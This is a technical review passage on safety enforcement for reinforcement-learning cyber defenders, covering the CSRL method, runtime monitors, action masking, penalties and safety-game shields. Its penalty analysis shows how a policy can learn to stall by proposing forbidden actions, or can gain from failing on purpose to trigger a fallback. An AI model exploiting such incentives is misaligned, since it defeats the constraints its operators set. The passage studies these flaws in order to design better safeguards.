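Dutta and colleagues close by claiming that CSRL guarantees all the requirements. Its design cannot support that claim for constraints it tests only after execution, because those tests detect a violation only after it has happened.

Research on runtime enforcement, which studies what a monitor can prevent by watching a running system, explains why. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe. When an action it can only observe breaks a rule, the monitor detects the violation but cannot prevent it.

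Their examples involve time, since no monitor can stop time from passing. A monitor can block logins to enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failure. But it cannot enforce a rule that a system must deliver within three time units of a request, because if the system does nothing, the deadline passes and there is no action to block.

Similarly, the utility's defender could use blocking to enforce a ban on reimaging a controller for three steps after a pump fault. Blocking could not enforce a rule that a reimaged controller must be running again within three steps, because by the time the controller is late, the only relevant action, the reimaging, was taken three steps earlier.

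CSRL cannot get around this just by treating an executed action as provisional until the later check has passed, because some effects cannot be undone. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) quotes an example in which a monitor lets a program send an email, waits for the reply and then detects the program doing something forbidden with it. By then, the monitor cannot take back the email. Similarly, if the defender reimages a healthy controller, the later check cannot undo the time the pump ran without control. Switching on one detector too many is easier to reverse, but the defender will still have exceeded the limit for a while.

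The penalty after a failed check may make a repeat less likely, but it does not guarantee that the next step will satisfy the constraint. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point about a version of their shield that also punishes the learner for each unsafe proposal. The shield prevents violations by replacing these proposals before execution, but they say that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. CSRL tests some constraints only after execution, and no component stops an action that violates one of these the next time the policy proposes it.

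If a constraint of this kind fails in only 1% of steps, independently each time, the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps is still 63%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it is about 10%.

The check before execution guarantees only that the defender will take no action that breaks the constraints, provided that the constraints are correct, the estimates are accurate and the defender carries out each action in a way that the solver approved. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), which analyses safeguards on AI systems, distinguishes the rule that such a safeguard enforces, which governs the actions a system may take, from a state invariant, a condition that holds in every state. For example, the utility may require that at least one server always stays reachable. CSRL can refuse to isolate the last reachable server, but if the intruder crashes it, the requirement fails without any defence action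 for the solver to block.

Basin and colleagues require an enforcement mechanism to be sound, meaning that it prevents every execution that breaks the rules, and transparent, meaning that it leaves every permitted execution alone. CSRL is not sound for the constraints it tests only after an action. It can also lose transparency if the constraint learner adds a false rule, because the solver would then block actions that meet all the utility's actual requirements.

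A more defensible claim is therefore that CSRL blocks actions it predicts will break the constraints it checks beforehand. For the other constraints, it detects violations and trains the policy to cause fewer of them.

### Unlimited proposals and no fallback action

Dutta and colleagues set no limit on how many proposals the policy can make in one time step. If the policy draws its actions at random and failing actions have 90% of the probability, the defender will need an average of ten proposals to find one that passes, with a 12% chance that the first twenty all fail. If the policy instead always picked its most probable action and that action failed, it would repeat the same proposal forever unless an update came in time or CSRL removed the action from its choices.

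Alshiekh and colleagues avoid this by having the learner submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. If none is safe, the shield picks a safe action that is not on the list. The list can't be longer than the number of available actions, so the search always ends. CSRL could form such a list from the probabilities that its policy already assigns.

CSRL also has no fallback action for when every proposal fails or the solver runs out of time. Khoury and Hallé distinguish actions that a monitor can only block from those it can also insert on its own. CSRL's published check only blocks actions, so the defender may take no action at all.

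Doing nothing can itself violate a constraint. If two running detectors draw 8 units of power and only 6 are now available, the defender has to switch one off or swap it for one that uses less power. The engineer therefore can't assume that "do nothing" is a safe fallback, and has to establish before an emergency that the chosen fallback meets the constraints in any state the network might reach.

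Dutta and colleagues don't name the solver or print the formulas, so other researchers cannot reproduce the check exactly or measure how often it would time out. This makes it hard to estimate how much a fallback is needed. A timeout is very unlikely with four detectors and linear constraints, but it could be routine with hundreds of devices or formulas that multiply unknowns together.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that, when it cannot verify that a proposed action is safe, substitutes one from a separate controller already proved safe. The substitute may perform worse than the policy's choice. A shield that intervenes only at the last moment can also make the system oscillate, because the policy repeatedly moves the system towards the safety limit and the shield moves it back. In the utility, a detector could switch on and off every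 few steps, leaving gaps in coverage that an intruder could use.

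## How a blocked action is fed back to the policy

PPO learns from records of past steps, each containing the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the probability the policy assigned to the action. When the solver blocks an action, the action the policy chose differs from what happens on the network, so the record can be filled in more than one way. The method used determines what the policy learns, and some methods make PPO's updates incorrect.

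### Four responses to a failed check

In the earlier case, one of the utility's two servers is down for maintenance, and the solver rejects a proposal to isolate the other.

CSRL penalises the proposal and has the policy make another. It records the isolation as the action, the negative of the penalty as the reward, and the current state as the next state. The policy's next proposal gets its own record.

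With masking, the solver tests every action before the policy chooses, and an action mask (a yes/no list) removes the ones that fail. The policy can then choose only a permitted action. If the mask removes isolation, for example, the policy might kill the intruder's process instead. The records hold that action with its ordinary reward and next state, and the blocked isolation never appears in them.

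Replacement lets the policy choose any action and substitutes a permitted one if the choice fails the check. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reports that the substitute is usually either a random permitted action or the output of a failsafe controller. The paper treats projection, which picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one, as a separate method. Closeness is meaningful when the policy asks for a large increase in detectors and gets a small one, but there is no obvious distance between isolating a server and killing a process.

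Silent blocking cancels the action without any signal to the learner. When an isolation action is blocked, the recorded transition still lists isolation as the action, but the reward and next state are those that follow from doing nothing.

| Response | Action stored | Reward stored | Next state stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise and ask again | the blocked proposal | minus the penalty | the same state |
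| Mask beforehand | a permitted action | its ordinary reward | the state it leads to |
| Replace | the proposal, the substitute, or both in separate records | the substitute's reward, or a penalty for the proposal | the state the substitute leads to |
| Block silently | the blocked proposal | the reward for doing nothing | the state after doing nothing |

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to score a proposed action that the shield replaces. The learner can penalize the proposal or give it the reward that the substitute earned. With the second method, the best policy may routinely propose unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. These proposals are harmless as long as the shield stays in place.

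Their argument that learning still converges requires the rule for choosing substitutes to stay constant. CSRL's constraint learner would break this condition if it added a constraint during training, because the same proposal would then lead to a different action.

Masking and replacement work only for checks that finish before the action. Of the four responses, only a penalty is available for the constraints that CSRL tests after the action.

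### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a rejected proposal uses up one time step and leaves the state unchanged. Let $p$ be the penalty and $V(s)$ the expected return from state $s$ if the defender takes the best permitted action. The rejected proposal is then worth $-p + \gamma V(s)$, and the learner prefers it to the permitted action when

$$-p + \gamma V(s) > V(s), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < -(1-\gamma)V(s)$$

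If $V(s)$ is positive, any positive penalty is large enough. If $V(s)$ is negative, the defender expects to lose points, and a rejection makes that loss count for less by delaying it a step.

If a state is worth −100, the penalty must exceed 1 with $\gamma = 0.99$, or 10 with $\gamma = 0.9$, to make a rejection worse than the state's current value. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a penalty of only 0.5, one rejection is worth −0.5 − 99 = −99.5, slightly better than −100. Being rejected at every step forever is worth −0.5/(1 − 0.99) = −50, which is much better, so the policy would learn to stall by repeatedly proposing the forbidden isolation.

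Negative action values are likely in CSRL because its reward subtracts points for reimaging and for an attacker who reaches the goal, and its only positive term is a bonus for ending the attack. When the attacker has almost won, every permitted action may have a negative value. Stalling would then help in a simulator where the attacker waits its turn, but a policy that stalled on a real network would lose because the attacker would not wait.

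CSRL avoids this problem because the policy makes its next proposal within the same time step. No discount applies between the two proposals, so a rejection is worth $-p + V(s)$, which is less than $V(s)$ for any positive penalty $p$.

The defender still needs a limit on retries, but this limit can reward repeated rejections if the fallback action is better than anything the policy can propose. Suppose the fallback runs after five rejections and calls an engineer, which is worth 20 points more than the best permitted action. The policy then gains by failing five times unless each rejection carries a penalty of at least 4 points.

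The advantage of same-step retries also depends on how the code stores rejected proposals. Dutta and colleagues used a standard PPO library, and such software normally discounts once per stored record. If their program stored each rejected proposal as an ordinary step, the thresholds of 1 and 10 would still apply. They do not describe how they stored rejected proposals.

The stated penalty depends on how severe the violation is. This is a sensible way to rank violations, but the threshold depends on $V(s)$, which measures how badly the defence is going. If rejections use up time, a trivial violation in a desperate state would need a large penalty.

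A much larger penalty is necessary if a rejection ends the episode. In *VAM* (2026), a case study in chess, a move outside the mask receives a fixed penalty and ends the run. The rejected choice is then worth $-p$, so in the state worth −100 the penalty must exceed 100, whatever the discount factor. In the limit of an infinite penalty, the best policy never chooses a forbidden action, which a mask achieves directly.

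### What penalties do to exploration

Some PPO software clips rewards, so a single very large penalty meant to clear every threshold would not reach the policy in full. The code used in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) rescales each reward and then clips it, usually to between −10 and 10.

Their experiments also show how a penalty can stop a policy from learning its task. They used PPO to train agents to harvest resources in μRTS, a small strategy game in which each action must name the map square of the unit to command. Usually only two squares hold a unit the agent can use, so a randomly chosen square is valid one time in eight on a 4 by 4 map, but only about one time in 290 on a 24 by 24 map.

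The agents received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. On the smallest map, agents with a penalty of 0.01 averaged a score of 40, which counted as solving the task. Those with a penalty of 1 made no invalid choices but harvested nothing. On the three larger maps, none of the four penalties produced an average score above 1, while agents with a mask averaged 40 on every map.

These results matter less for CSRL's own test than for a defender that edits firewall rules and has thousands of possible actions. The policy in CSRL's test has only 14 actions, so even if ten of them failed the check, random proposals would find a permitted one in 3.5 attempts on average.

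A penalty can also discourage an action in states where it is valid. A neural network uses many of the same internal features across states, so penalizing an action in one state changes its probability in others. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) reports that this effect can suppress valid actions exponentially in states the learner has not yet visited. At the utility, penalties for isolating the last reachable server could teach the policy to avoid isolating either server, even when both are running.

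However, penalising blocked actions sometimes helps training. Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking for balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone. All three methods kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Adding a penalty whenever the safety check stepped in improved training further.

Alshiekh and colleagues found the opposite in one of their tests, where a robot had to visit two regions of a grid without hitting a wall or another robot. The learner found the best path only when it submitted three ranked proposals and received no penalty; otherwise it settled on a worse one. None of these tasks involves a computer network, so the right penalty for a defender has to come from tests on that defender.

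### When PPO records the wrong probability

The policy gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities $\pi(i)$. When an action appears in a record, a basic policy-gradient update raises its score and lowers the others in proportion to the advantage $A$. If the advantage is negative, the directions reverse. If every action turned out equally well, these changes should cancel on average, because the records would contain no reason to prefer any action.

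They cancel only if each action appears in the records as often as the policy would choose it. Let $b(i)$ be how often action $i$ actually appears. When every action has the same advantage $A$, the average change to the score of action $i$ is proportional to

$$\big(b(i) - \pi(i)\big)A$$

Suppose the policy gives probability 0.6 to isolating the last server, 0.3 to killing the intruder's process and 0.1 to doing nothing. The check replaces every isolation with killing the process, so the defender kills the process 90% of the time. The program stores that action with the policy's original probability for it, 0.3.

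Suppose the intruder is unusually skilful and results are worse than expected, with an advantage of −1. The formula gives $(0 - 0.6) \times (-1) = +0.6$ for isolation and $(0.9 - 0.3) \times (-1) = -0.6$ for killing the process. The update makes isolation, the forbidden action, more likely, although the defender never executed it and the records contain no evidence in its favour.

PPO's clipping does not correct this error. At the start of an update, the old and new policies are the same, so their probability ratio is 1 whether or not the stored probability matches what the defender did. Clipping then limits how far the ratio moves, but the update starts in the wrong direction.

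The program can store this step correctly in two ways. It can record the isolation with its probability of 0.6 and the reward the substitute earned, which treats the check as part of the environment, or it can record killing the process with its true probability of 0.9. CSRL's penalties are also consistent if the program records each proposal with the probability the policy gave it.

Silent blocking can produce the same mismatch if the defender keeps drawing actions until one passes and stores only the accepted one. In the example, it would then kill the process 75% of the time and do nothing 25% of the time, while the stored probabilities would still be 0.3 and 0.1.

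Huang and Ontañón tested a mathematically equivalent procedure, which they call naive masking. It worked better than the theory might suggest. The agents averaged at least 38.5 on every map and scored 59.6 on the smallest, more than with correct masking. But their policies changed far more between updates than any others in the study, and on the largest map they needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking. This makes naive masking a poor choice for a network defender, since PPO's main attraction is that it changes the policy in small steps.

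### Why masking avoids the mismatch

A correct mask replaces each forbidden action's score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the program converts the scores into probabilities. This reduces that action's probability to practically zero. The program then uses these probabilities both to sample an action and to update the policy.

In Huang and Ontañón's worked example, four actions have equal scores and the third is forbidden. Without a mask each has probability 0.25, and with one the three permitted actions have probability 0.33 each. Suppose the agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. The changes to the four scores are then proportional to:

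| Probabilities used in the update | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (forbidden) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Masked | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

With the mask, the update does not change the forbidden action's score. The frequencies $b(i)$ also match the probabilities, so the false preference in the server example disappears.

Huang and Ontañón were the first to prove that this update is a valid policy gradient. In any state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the standard policy gradient theorem applies to the masked policy. With PPO, the program must store the mask with each step, because the old and new probabilities are comparable only under the same mask.

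The main drawback of masking is the computation it requires. CSRL needs one solver query for each proposal, while a mask for its 14 actions needs up to 14 queries per step. At 10 milliseconds per query, masking would add up to about 39 hours of solving over a million training steps, compared with nearly three hours for one query per step. The gap narrows if the policy's proposals often fail, and an engineer can run the mask's queries in parallel. A mask also needs at least one permitted action in every state, and checking actions one at a time cannot ensure that there is one.

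The policy learns nothing about the actions a mask hides. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average score fell from 40 to 34 on the smallest map and to 17 on the largest, where the agents chose an invalid square about 150 times per game. A defender trained with a mask therefore needs its solver throughout deployment.

### Learning the mask from exact scores

Computing a mask in advance may be impractical if each check is slow. In civil engineering, for example, a single check may require an extensive simulation of a building design. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) studies how a learner can discover the mask by trying actions.

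The paper's objection to penalties is that they combine an exact check result and a noisy reward in one number. One attempt settles whether an action is allowed in a given state, but the learner has to average rewards over many attempts. Once the program adds the penalty to the reward, the learner treats both as noisy and may repeat a violation that the check has already detected. The argument is plausible, but the paper's main experiments compare two of its own algorithms and do not test either against penalties.

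In their model, the learner knows $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$ of each state and action. The validity score is a weighted sum of the features,

$$y = \phi(s,a)^\top u^*$$

where the weights $u^*$ are unknown. The action is valid if the score is positive. Each attempt reveals the exact score, whether or not the action is valid.

Suppose the two features are the spare power and the number of detectors to switch on. With 10 units spare, the learner tries four detectors and gets a score of −2, then tries two and gets a score of 4. Only the weights 1 and −3 fit both results. The learner can then calculate that three detectors with 8 units spare would score −1, without having to try that combination.

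Each attempt that gives new information about the weights removes at least one of the $d$ unknowns. A learner that never takes an action that can be deduced to be invalid therefore makes at most $d$ mistakes, however many states and actions there are.

In this model, each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and an invalid action stops all further reward for the episode. One mistake therefore loses at most $H$, the number of steps in an episode. One algorithm always acts on the most favourable mask that still fits the results, and its total loss is at most $dH$, where $d$ is the number of features. No algorithm can guarantee a total loss below $H(d-1)/4$ over a long run of episodes. With 20 features and 100 steps, the upper bound is 2,000 and the lower bound is 475.

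Their other algorithm looks for ways to gather information while giving up little reward, for example by collecting most of the reward first and trying an uncertain action near the end of the episode. They also tested masks that change between tasks. In 1,000 small random problems, starting from what was known about a similar earlier mask reduced losses, and reduced them more when the two masks were closer. This could help the utility after a small change in its power limit.

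A cyber defender would break most of the model's assumptions:

- An SMT solver returns sat, unsat or unknown, not a score. A yes or no narrows the range of possible weights but does not pin them down. For the power limit, the defender could calculate how far the cheapest set of detectors falls above or below the cap.
- CSRL requires a minimum number of detectors and also limits their energy use. If two or three detectors are allowed but one or four are not, no single weighted sum based only on their number gives the right answer. Extra features could solve this, but someone would have to know which ones to include.
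- The learner must see the true state, whereas a network defender sees only alerts and risk scores.
- The feedback must be free of noise and the mask must stay fixed within a task. Measured energy use varies, and CSRL can add constraints while it runs.
- An invalid action must lead to a dead end where the reward is zero. In CSRL it leaves the state unchanged. If a defender expected to lose 100 points, a dead end worth zero would be an attractive escape.

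The objection to penalties is still useful without the rest of the model. A proposal that fails will fail again within the same time step, so CSRL could remove it from the policy's choices until the next step. The program would then have to record each later proposal in that step with its probability among the remaining choices.

### Learning the mask from yes-or-no labels

NSAM, the system in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026), needs only a yes-or-no label for each attempt, but people must also supply the rules as two kinds of logical formula. Domain constraints describe which situations are possible, such as that a Sudoku square cannot contain both a 1 and a 2. An action's precondition describes what must be true before the learner may take it, such as that a 1 is not already in the same row or column.

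The learner receives an image or a list of numbers, not statements such as "this square contains a 1", so NSAM trains a neural network to estimate which statements are true. Its estimates go into a logical circuit that gives zero probability to any combination of statements the domain constraints rule out. NSAM takes the most probable combination, tests each action's precondition against it and masks the actions that fail. It then trains the masked policy with PPO.

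NSAM updates its neural network every 1,000 steps using labels that record whether an attempted action led to a violation. The mask improves as training goes on.

Han and colleagues tested NSAM on 16 puzzle tasks: Sudoku, Sudoku with handwritten digits, placing chess queens so that none attacks another, and colouring graphs. Between 0.1% and 6.1% of NSAM's episodes had at least one violation, depending on the task, compared with over 98% of ordinary PPO's on 14 of the 16 tasks. A version of PPO that learns from a separate penalty for violations did no better on those 14. On the largest ordinary Sudoku, NSAM's average reward was 2.7 and PPO's was −5.2.

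Part of this advantage comes from the formulas, which the two PPO methods did not have. In one test, after training on a single violation, the cost-based PPO lowered the probability of that one action, while NSAM lowered the probabilities of four related actions that broke the same rule. When Han and colleagues replaced the logical circuit with an ordinary neural network, performance became highly unstable.

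NSAM could help a network defender that has written rules but only indirect evidence about the state, such as alerts and risk scores. But its mask depends on an accurate estimate of the state, which is harder to get when an intruder is trying to stay hidden than in Sudoku, where the grid shows everything the rules depend on. NSAM also has to violate rules to learn, and does so more often early in training, so a defender would have to do this part of its learning in a simulator. Even the final violation rate of a few percent is too high for rules that the utility can check exactly, so a solver working from the known server status and power limits is the better choice for those rules.

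### Masks from written preconditions

Engineers can write the mask directly if they know the rules and the defender can see the relevant facts. Hicks and colleagues recommend masking invalid actions in training environments for cyber defence, because otherwise the defender wastes training time on choices with no value, some of which may cause undefined behaviour. They point to a proposal by Molina-Markham and colleagues to describe defence tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which states what must be true before each action, and to derive the masks from those preconditions.

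At the utility, the defender would isolate the first server only if the operators can reach the second, and would switch on a 3-unit detector only if at least 3 units of power are spare. Each precondition turns a requirement about an action's result into a condition the defender can test beforehand.

The recommendation covers actions that are not meaningful or feasible in the current state, such as reimaging a machine that is already being reimaged. Isolating the last server is feasible, so a mask that copies only the simulator's technical preconditions will leave that action available. Unless the preconditions also include the utility's own requirements, the solver still has to check those requirements separately.

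## Why a permitted next step may still lead to a violation

Before execution, CSRL checks only the next action, as does a mask built from the same rules. An action can pass because its immediate result breaks no rule, yet leave the network in a state where the intruder's next move makes a violation unavoidable.

### Two directory servers

Suppose the water utility adds two directory servers, A and B, which check passwords when staff log in. Either can do the job alone. Two rules must hold at the end of every defender turn:

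- At least one directory server is online.
- No server that the defender knows to be compromised is online.

The intruder and the defender take turns. The intruder can compromise one online server per turn, and the defender learns of it at once. On its turn, the defender can isolate one server, reimage one server or do nothing. An isolated server stays offline until the defender reimages it. A reimaged server goes offline and comes back clean just before the defender's next turn.

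The intruder compromises A, and the policy proposes to isolate it. With A offline and B online and clean, both rules would hold, so the isolation passes the check. The intruder then compromises B, and every action now breaks a rule. Isolating or reimaging B leaves no directory server online, while doing nothing or reimaging A leaves a compromised server online.

The defender made the mistake one turn earlier. If it had reimaged A then, A would have been back in time to handle logins while the defender reimaged B. Checking one action at a time cannot distinguish these two choices, because their immediate results are the same under both rules.

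CSRL would handle this dead end badly because the solver would reject every proposal, and the penalties would apply to the actions proposed there rather than to the isolation that caused it. The returns would carry part of the penalty back to the isolation, but only after the policy had reached the dead end often enough in training.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before the edge, so a controller that checks only whether the next metre is road will brake too late.

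### Working backwards from the violations

A shield avoids such traps by treating the defence as a safety game between the defender and the attacker. Each position consists of the state of the network and whose turn it is. Positions that break a rule are unsafe, and the defender wins if play never reaches one. The game includes no assumptions about the attacker's habits, so a winning defence must work against every move the attacker could make.

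To solve the game, a program starts with the set of unsafe positions, $U$, and repeatedly adds positions from which the attacker can force play into the set. If it is the attacker's turn, one move into the set is enough. If it is the defender's turn, every available action must lead into the set. With $V_A$ for the attacker's positions and $V_D$ for the defender's, each round computes

$$A_0 = U$$

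$$A_{k+1} = A_k \cup \{v \in V_A : \text{some move from } v \text{ leads into } A_k\} \cup \{v \in V_D : \text{every action from } v \text{ leads into } A_k\}$$

The program stops when a round adds no new positions to the set. The positions outside the set form the winning region, from which the defender can obey the rules forever.

In the directory example, the two servers are interchangeable, so only seven kinds of position break no rule. Four occur on the defender's turn: both servers clean, one clean and one compromised, one clean and one isolated, and one compromised and one isolated. Three occur on the attacker's turn: both clean, one clean and one isolated, and one clean and one being reinstalled.

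Round one adds the defender's position with one server compromised and one isolated, since every action from there breaks a rule. Round two adds the attacker's position with one server clean and one isolated, because the attacker can compromise the clean server and reach the position just added. Round three adds nothing, so the other five positions form the winning region.

The shield permits an action if the resulting position is in the winning region:

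| Servers on the defender's turn | Actions that pass a one-step check | Actions the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean | do nothing, isolate either, reimage either | do nothing, reimage either |
| One clean, one compromised | isolate or reimage the compromised one | reimage the compromised one |
| One clean, one isolated | do nothing, reimage the isolated one | reimage the isolated one |
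| One compromised, one isolated | none | none |

Play never reaches the case in the last row if the defender starts in the winning region and follows the shield. Every defender position in the region has at least one permitted action, because the program removes positions that have none, and no attacker move from the region leads out of it.

The look-ahead can also be done before the defender runs. In this example, a position at the end of the defender's turn is in the winning region if neither rule is broken and neither server is isolated. If an engineer adds "no directory server is left isolated" to CSRL's constraints, the ordinary check on one action is enough for this game.

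Some rules depend on the past as well as the present. Alshiekh and colleagues mention a rule that a valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. To handle such a rule, the program adds a small state machine to track the elapsed time and includes the machine's current state in each position. The model of the network can otherwise be quite coarse, as long as it includes everything the real network and attacker can do.

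### Shielded analysis of a small network

Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, solve a safety game for a network of five hosts: an internet-facing gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. Six one-way links determine where an intruder can spread. A forgotten remote-access rule created one of these links, which leads from the gateway to the workstation and bypasses the web server.

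Each host is clean, compromised but undetected, compromised and detected, isolated by the defender, or destroyed by the attacker. A destroyed host is offline until the defender repairs it. On each turn the defender can monitor, isolate, restore or repair one host, or do nothing. The attacker can spread to a linked host, destroy a host it controls, or do nothing.

The defender and the attacker have separate specifications. The defender must never let the database and the backup server both be compromised or destroyed at the same time, and must keep at least three hosts active. The attacker may choose to destroy a host at most twice, and attempts that have no effect count toward this limit.

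The defender's specification determines which positions are unsafe. The attacker's specification limits the moves available to the attacker. A third attempt at destruction should not count as unsafe, because the attacker could then win any game by exceeding its own limit. Keeping the specifications separate also lets an engineer change the assumed threat without changing the safety rules. Hsain and Almuhammadi prove that restricting the attacker further never shrinks the defender's winning region.

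The game has 150,000 positions, of which 100,000 already break a rule. In four rounds, the backward computation marked another 26,270 as unsafe, leaving 23,730 in the winning region. The attacker could therefore force a violation from more than half of the positions that did not yet break a rule. A one-step check would not recognise any of these 26,270 positions as dangerous. The count includes positions that can never arise in play, so it does not measure how likely the defender is to reach a dangerous one.

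The starting position, with one host compromised, is in the winning region, so there is a defence that works against every attacker that stays within the limit. If the position were outside the region, no such defence would exist, since in a finite safety game exactly one side can force a win from each position. Training cannot prove that no defence exists, because a defender that keeps losing may have learned badly.

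Hsain and Almuhammadi then changed the network or one of the specifications in four ways. For each version, they trained a defender and an attacker against each other, with both confined to the winning region, and measured the average share of hosts that stayed clean.

| Version | Positions in the winning region | Share of defender actions permitted | Hosts clean on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference network | 23,730 | 72% | 53.9% |
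| 13 links instead of 6 | 23,310 | 71% | 22.7% |
| No limit on destruction | 20,526 | 46% | 47.5% |
| Two active hosts are enough | 33,966 | 82% | 77.9% |
| Bypass link removed | 23,858 | 73% | 80.7% |

All five versions of the network were certified as defensible. The version with extra links kept 22.7% of its hosts clean and the version without the bypass kept 80.7%, although their winning regions differ in size by only 548 positions.

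The gap arises because the links affect how fast an intruder spreads but not which actions the defender can take. Removing the bypass left the first two rounds of the backward computation unchanged and shortened the last two, where the attacker needs three or four moves to force a violation.

The safety rules also allow a lot of damage. A compromised host still counts as active, so the attacker can hold the gateway, the web server and the workstation without breaking either rule. A shield enforces only the rules it is given, so an owner who wants most hosts to stay clean has to add a rule for that or use a reward that favors clean hosts.

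The size of the winning region therefore does not reliably indicate how well a network withstands attack. With no limit on destruction, the region is smaller than with extra links, but the defender kept more than twice as many hosts clean. The attacker can destroy only hosts it already controls, so destruction never directly reduces the number of clean hosts. Accepting two active hosts gives the largest region, partly because the requirement is weaker.

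The method lists every position and produces a shield that is a lookup table from positions to permitted actions. This differs greatly from CSRL, which queries a solver for each proposed action. Each extra host multiplies the number of positions by five, so the 13 hosts of CAGE 2 would give about 59 billion positions with the same small state machines.

The method also assumes that both sides see the full state. A defender that sees only alerts may not know which row of the table applies, because this can depend on whether a host has an undetected compromise. Hsain and Almuhammadi propose the method for comparing designs before deployment, and it suits that purpose better than controlling a live network.

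### Looking ahead with numbers

A program cannot list every position if the state includes a quantity with infinitely many possible values, such as battery charge, but a single formula can cover them all.

Suppose a power cut at the utility will last three more turns. The detectors run on a battery that holds 10 units, each detector draws 3 units per turn, and at least one must stay on. The policy proposes switching on two. They would use 6 units this turn, which the battery can supply, so the action passes a one-step check. But the remaining 4 units cannot keep even one detector on for the last two turns, which would take 6.

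With charge $b$ and $k$ turns left, the defender can last the power cut exactly when

$$b \ge 3k$$

The states that satisfy this inequality form the winning region. A draw of $d$ units is permitted if it leaves the defender inside the region, so that $b - d \ge 3(k-1)$. The solver can check this condition in a single linear query. With 10 units and three turns left, $d$ can be at most 4, which allows only one detector. If a detector might draw up to half a unit more than usual, the condition for the winning region becomes $b \ge 3.5k$, and 10 units are no longer enough to guarantee three turns.

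Here the winning region is easy to find by hand. For more complicated rules, *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for building the shield automatically. The rules combine linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators such as "always" and "at the next step", with the arithmetic statements that SMT solvers handle.

Much like the lazy approach to SMT, the method first replaces each arithmetic statement with a true-or-false placeholder. It then adds a formula that records which combinations of placeholder values the system can still produce after each kind of input. An ordinary synthesis program solves the resulting true-or-false game. While the system runs, a solver converts the chosen combination back into numbers.

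In the running example, the environment chooses an integer $x$ at each step and the system outputs an integer $y$. If $x$ is below 10, the next $y$ must be above 9. If $x$ is 10 or more, the current $y$ must be at most $x$. A system that always outputs 10 satisfies both rules. Suppose $x$ is 5 and then 10, and the controller proposes 11 at the second step. The first input requires a number above 9 and the second requires at most 10, so the shield replaces 11 with 10, the only integer that meets both requirements.

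The shield can follow a single winning strategy or use the whole winning region. A shield built on one strategy may override a safe action because it differs from the strategy's choice. Using the whole region leads to fewer needless corrections but takes longer to compute. In either case, the solver in Rodríguez and colleagues' method can return the permitted number closest to the one proposed. For the utility, that could mean cutting a request for five detectors to four rather than one.

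### Which numerical rules a program can decide

The method is guaranteed to finish only if the solver can decide every formula of the form "there is a choice such that, for all outcomes, the rule holds". Linear integer arithmetic and real arithmetic with multiplication both meet this condition.

A shield is harder to find when a rule carries a number from one step to the next. The battery needs such a rule, for example "the charge now is the previous charge minus the previous draw". Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a formula which refers to earlier values this way can require unlimited memory, so a program that looks for a shield may never finish.

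They avoid the problem by restricting rules to what they call the anticipation fragment, which covers cases where the present state and action fully determine the part of the next state that matters for safety. An engineer can then divide the battery's charge into a fixed number of bands and write a rule that if the charge minus the draw falls in a given band, the next charge is in that band. The rule no longer refers to past values, and a program can always decide whether a shield exists. But the formula records only the band, so the shield has to allow for every charge within it. Wide bands would make the shield more cautious than necessary.

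The same rewriting works for rules that cover a limited number of past steps. Kim and colleagues tested it on a robot that must reach a target in an unfamiliar space. The robot must avoid obstacles and must not repeat an action in the same place within a set number of steps. The second rule stops it from going back and forth endlessly. A network defender could use a similar rule to avoid switching a detector on and off every few turns.

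### When no action is permitted

An SMT query checks whether some choice of values satisfies a formula. A shield needs a stronger property called realizability, which means that the system always has a response that satisfies the rules, whatever the environment does. Kim and colleagues call a shield with this property a proper shield. According to their comparison of methods, a solver such as Z3 can find a safe alternative to a bad action but cannot, on its own, guarantee that one exists. CSRL's check before execution cannot guarantee this either.

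Testing does not reliably reveal whether a shield can run out of permitted actions. Kim and colleagues ran their robot for 500 episodes under each of nine versions of the rule against repetition, without first checking that the rules were realizable. In the worst version, the shield ran out of permitted actions in 336 episodes. In another version, which covered the last 100 steps and divided the possible actions finely, the shield never ran out, although the formal check showed that it could.

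Zero failures in 500 episodes is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6% per episode. That rate might be tolerable for a robot among randomly placed obstacles. But an intruder would deliberately look for the rare state that causes a failure, so a network defender needs the formal check more than the robot does.

Kim and colleagues concede that requiring a permitted action in every state can be too strict, since a shielded system may never reach some states. In the directory server example, the state with one server compromised and the other isolated has no permitted action, but a defender that starts with two clean servers and follows the shield never reaches it.

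Sometimes the winning region is empty. Suppose reinstalling either directory server, A or B, takes two turns instead of one. The intruder compromises A, and the defender has to take it offline to comply with the rules. The intruder then compromises B while A is still offline, and every action available to the defender breaks a rule. Even reinstalling A immediately doesn't prevent this, so no shield can protect both servers.

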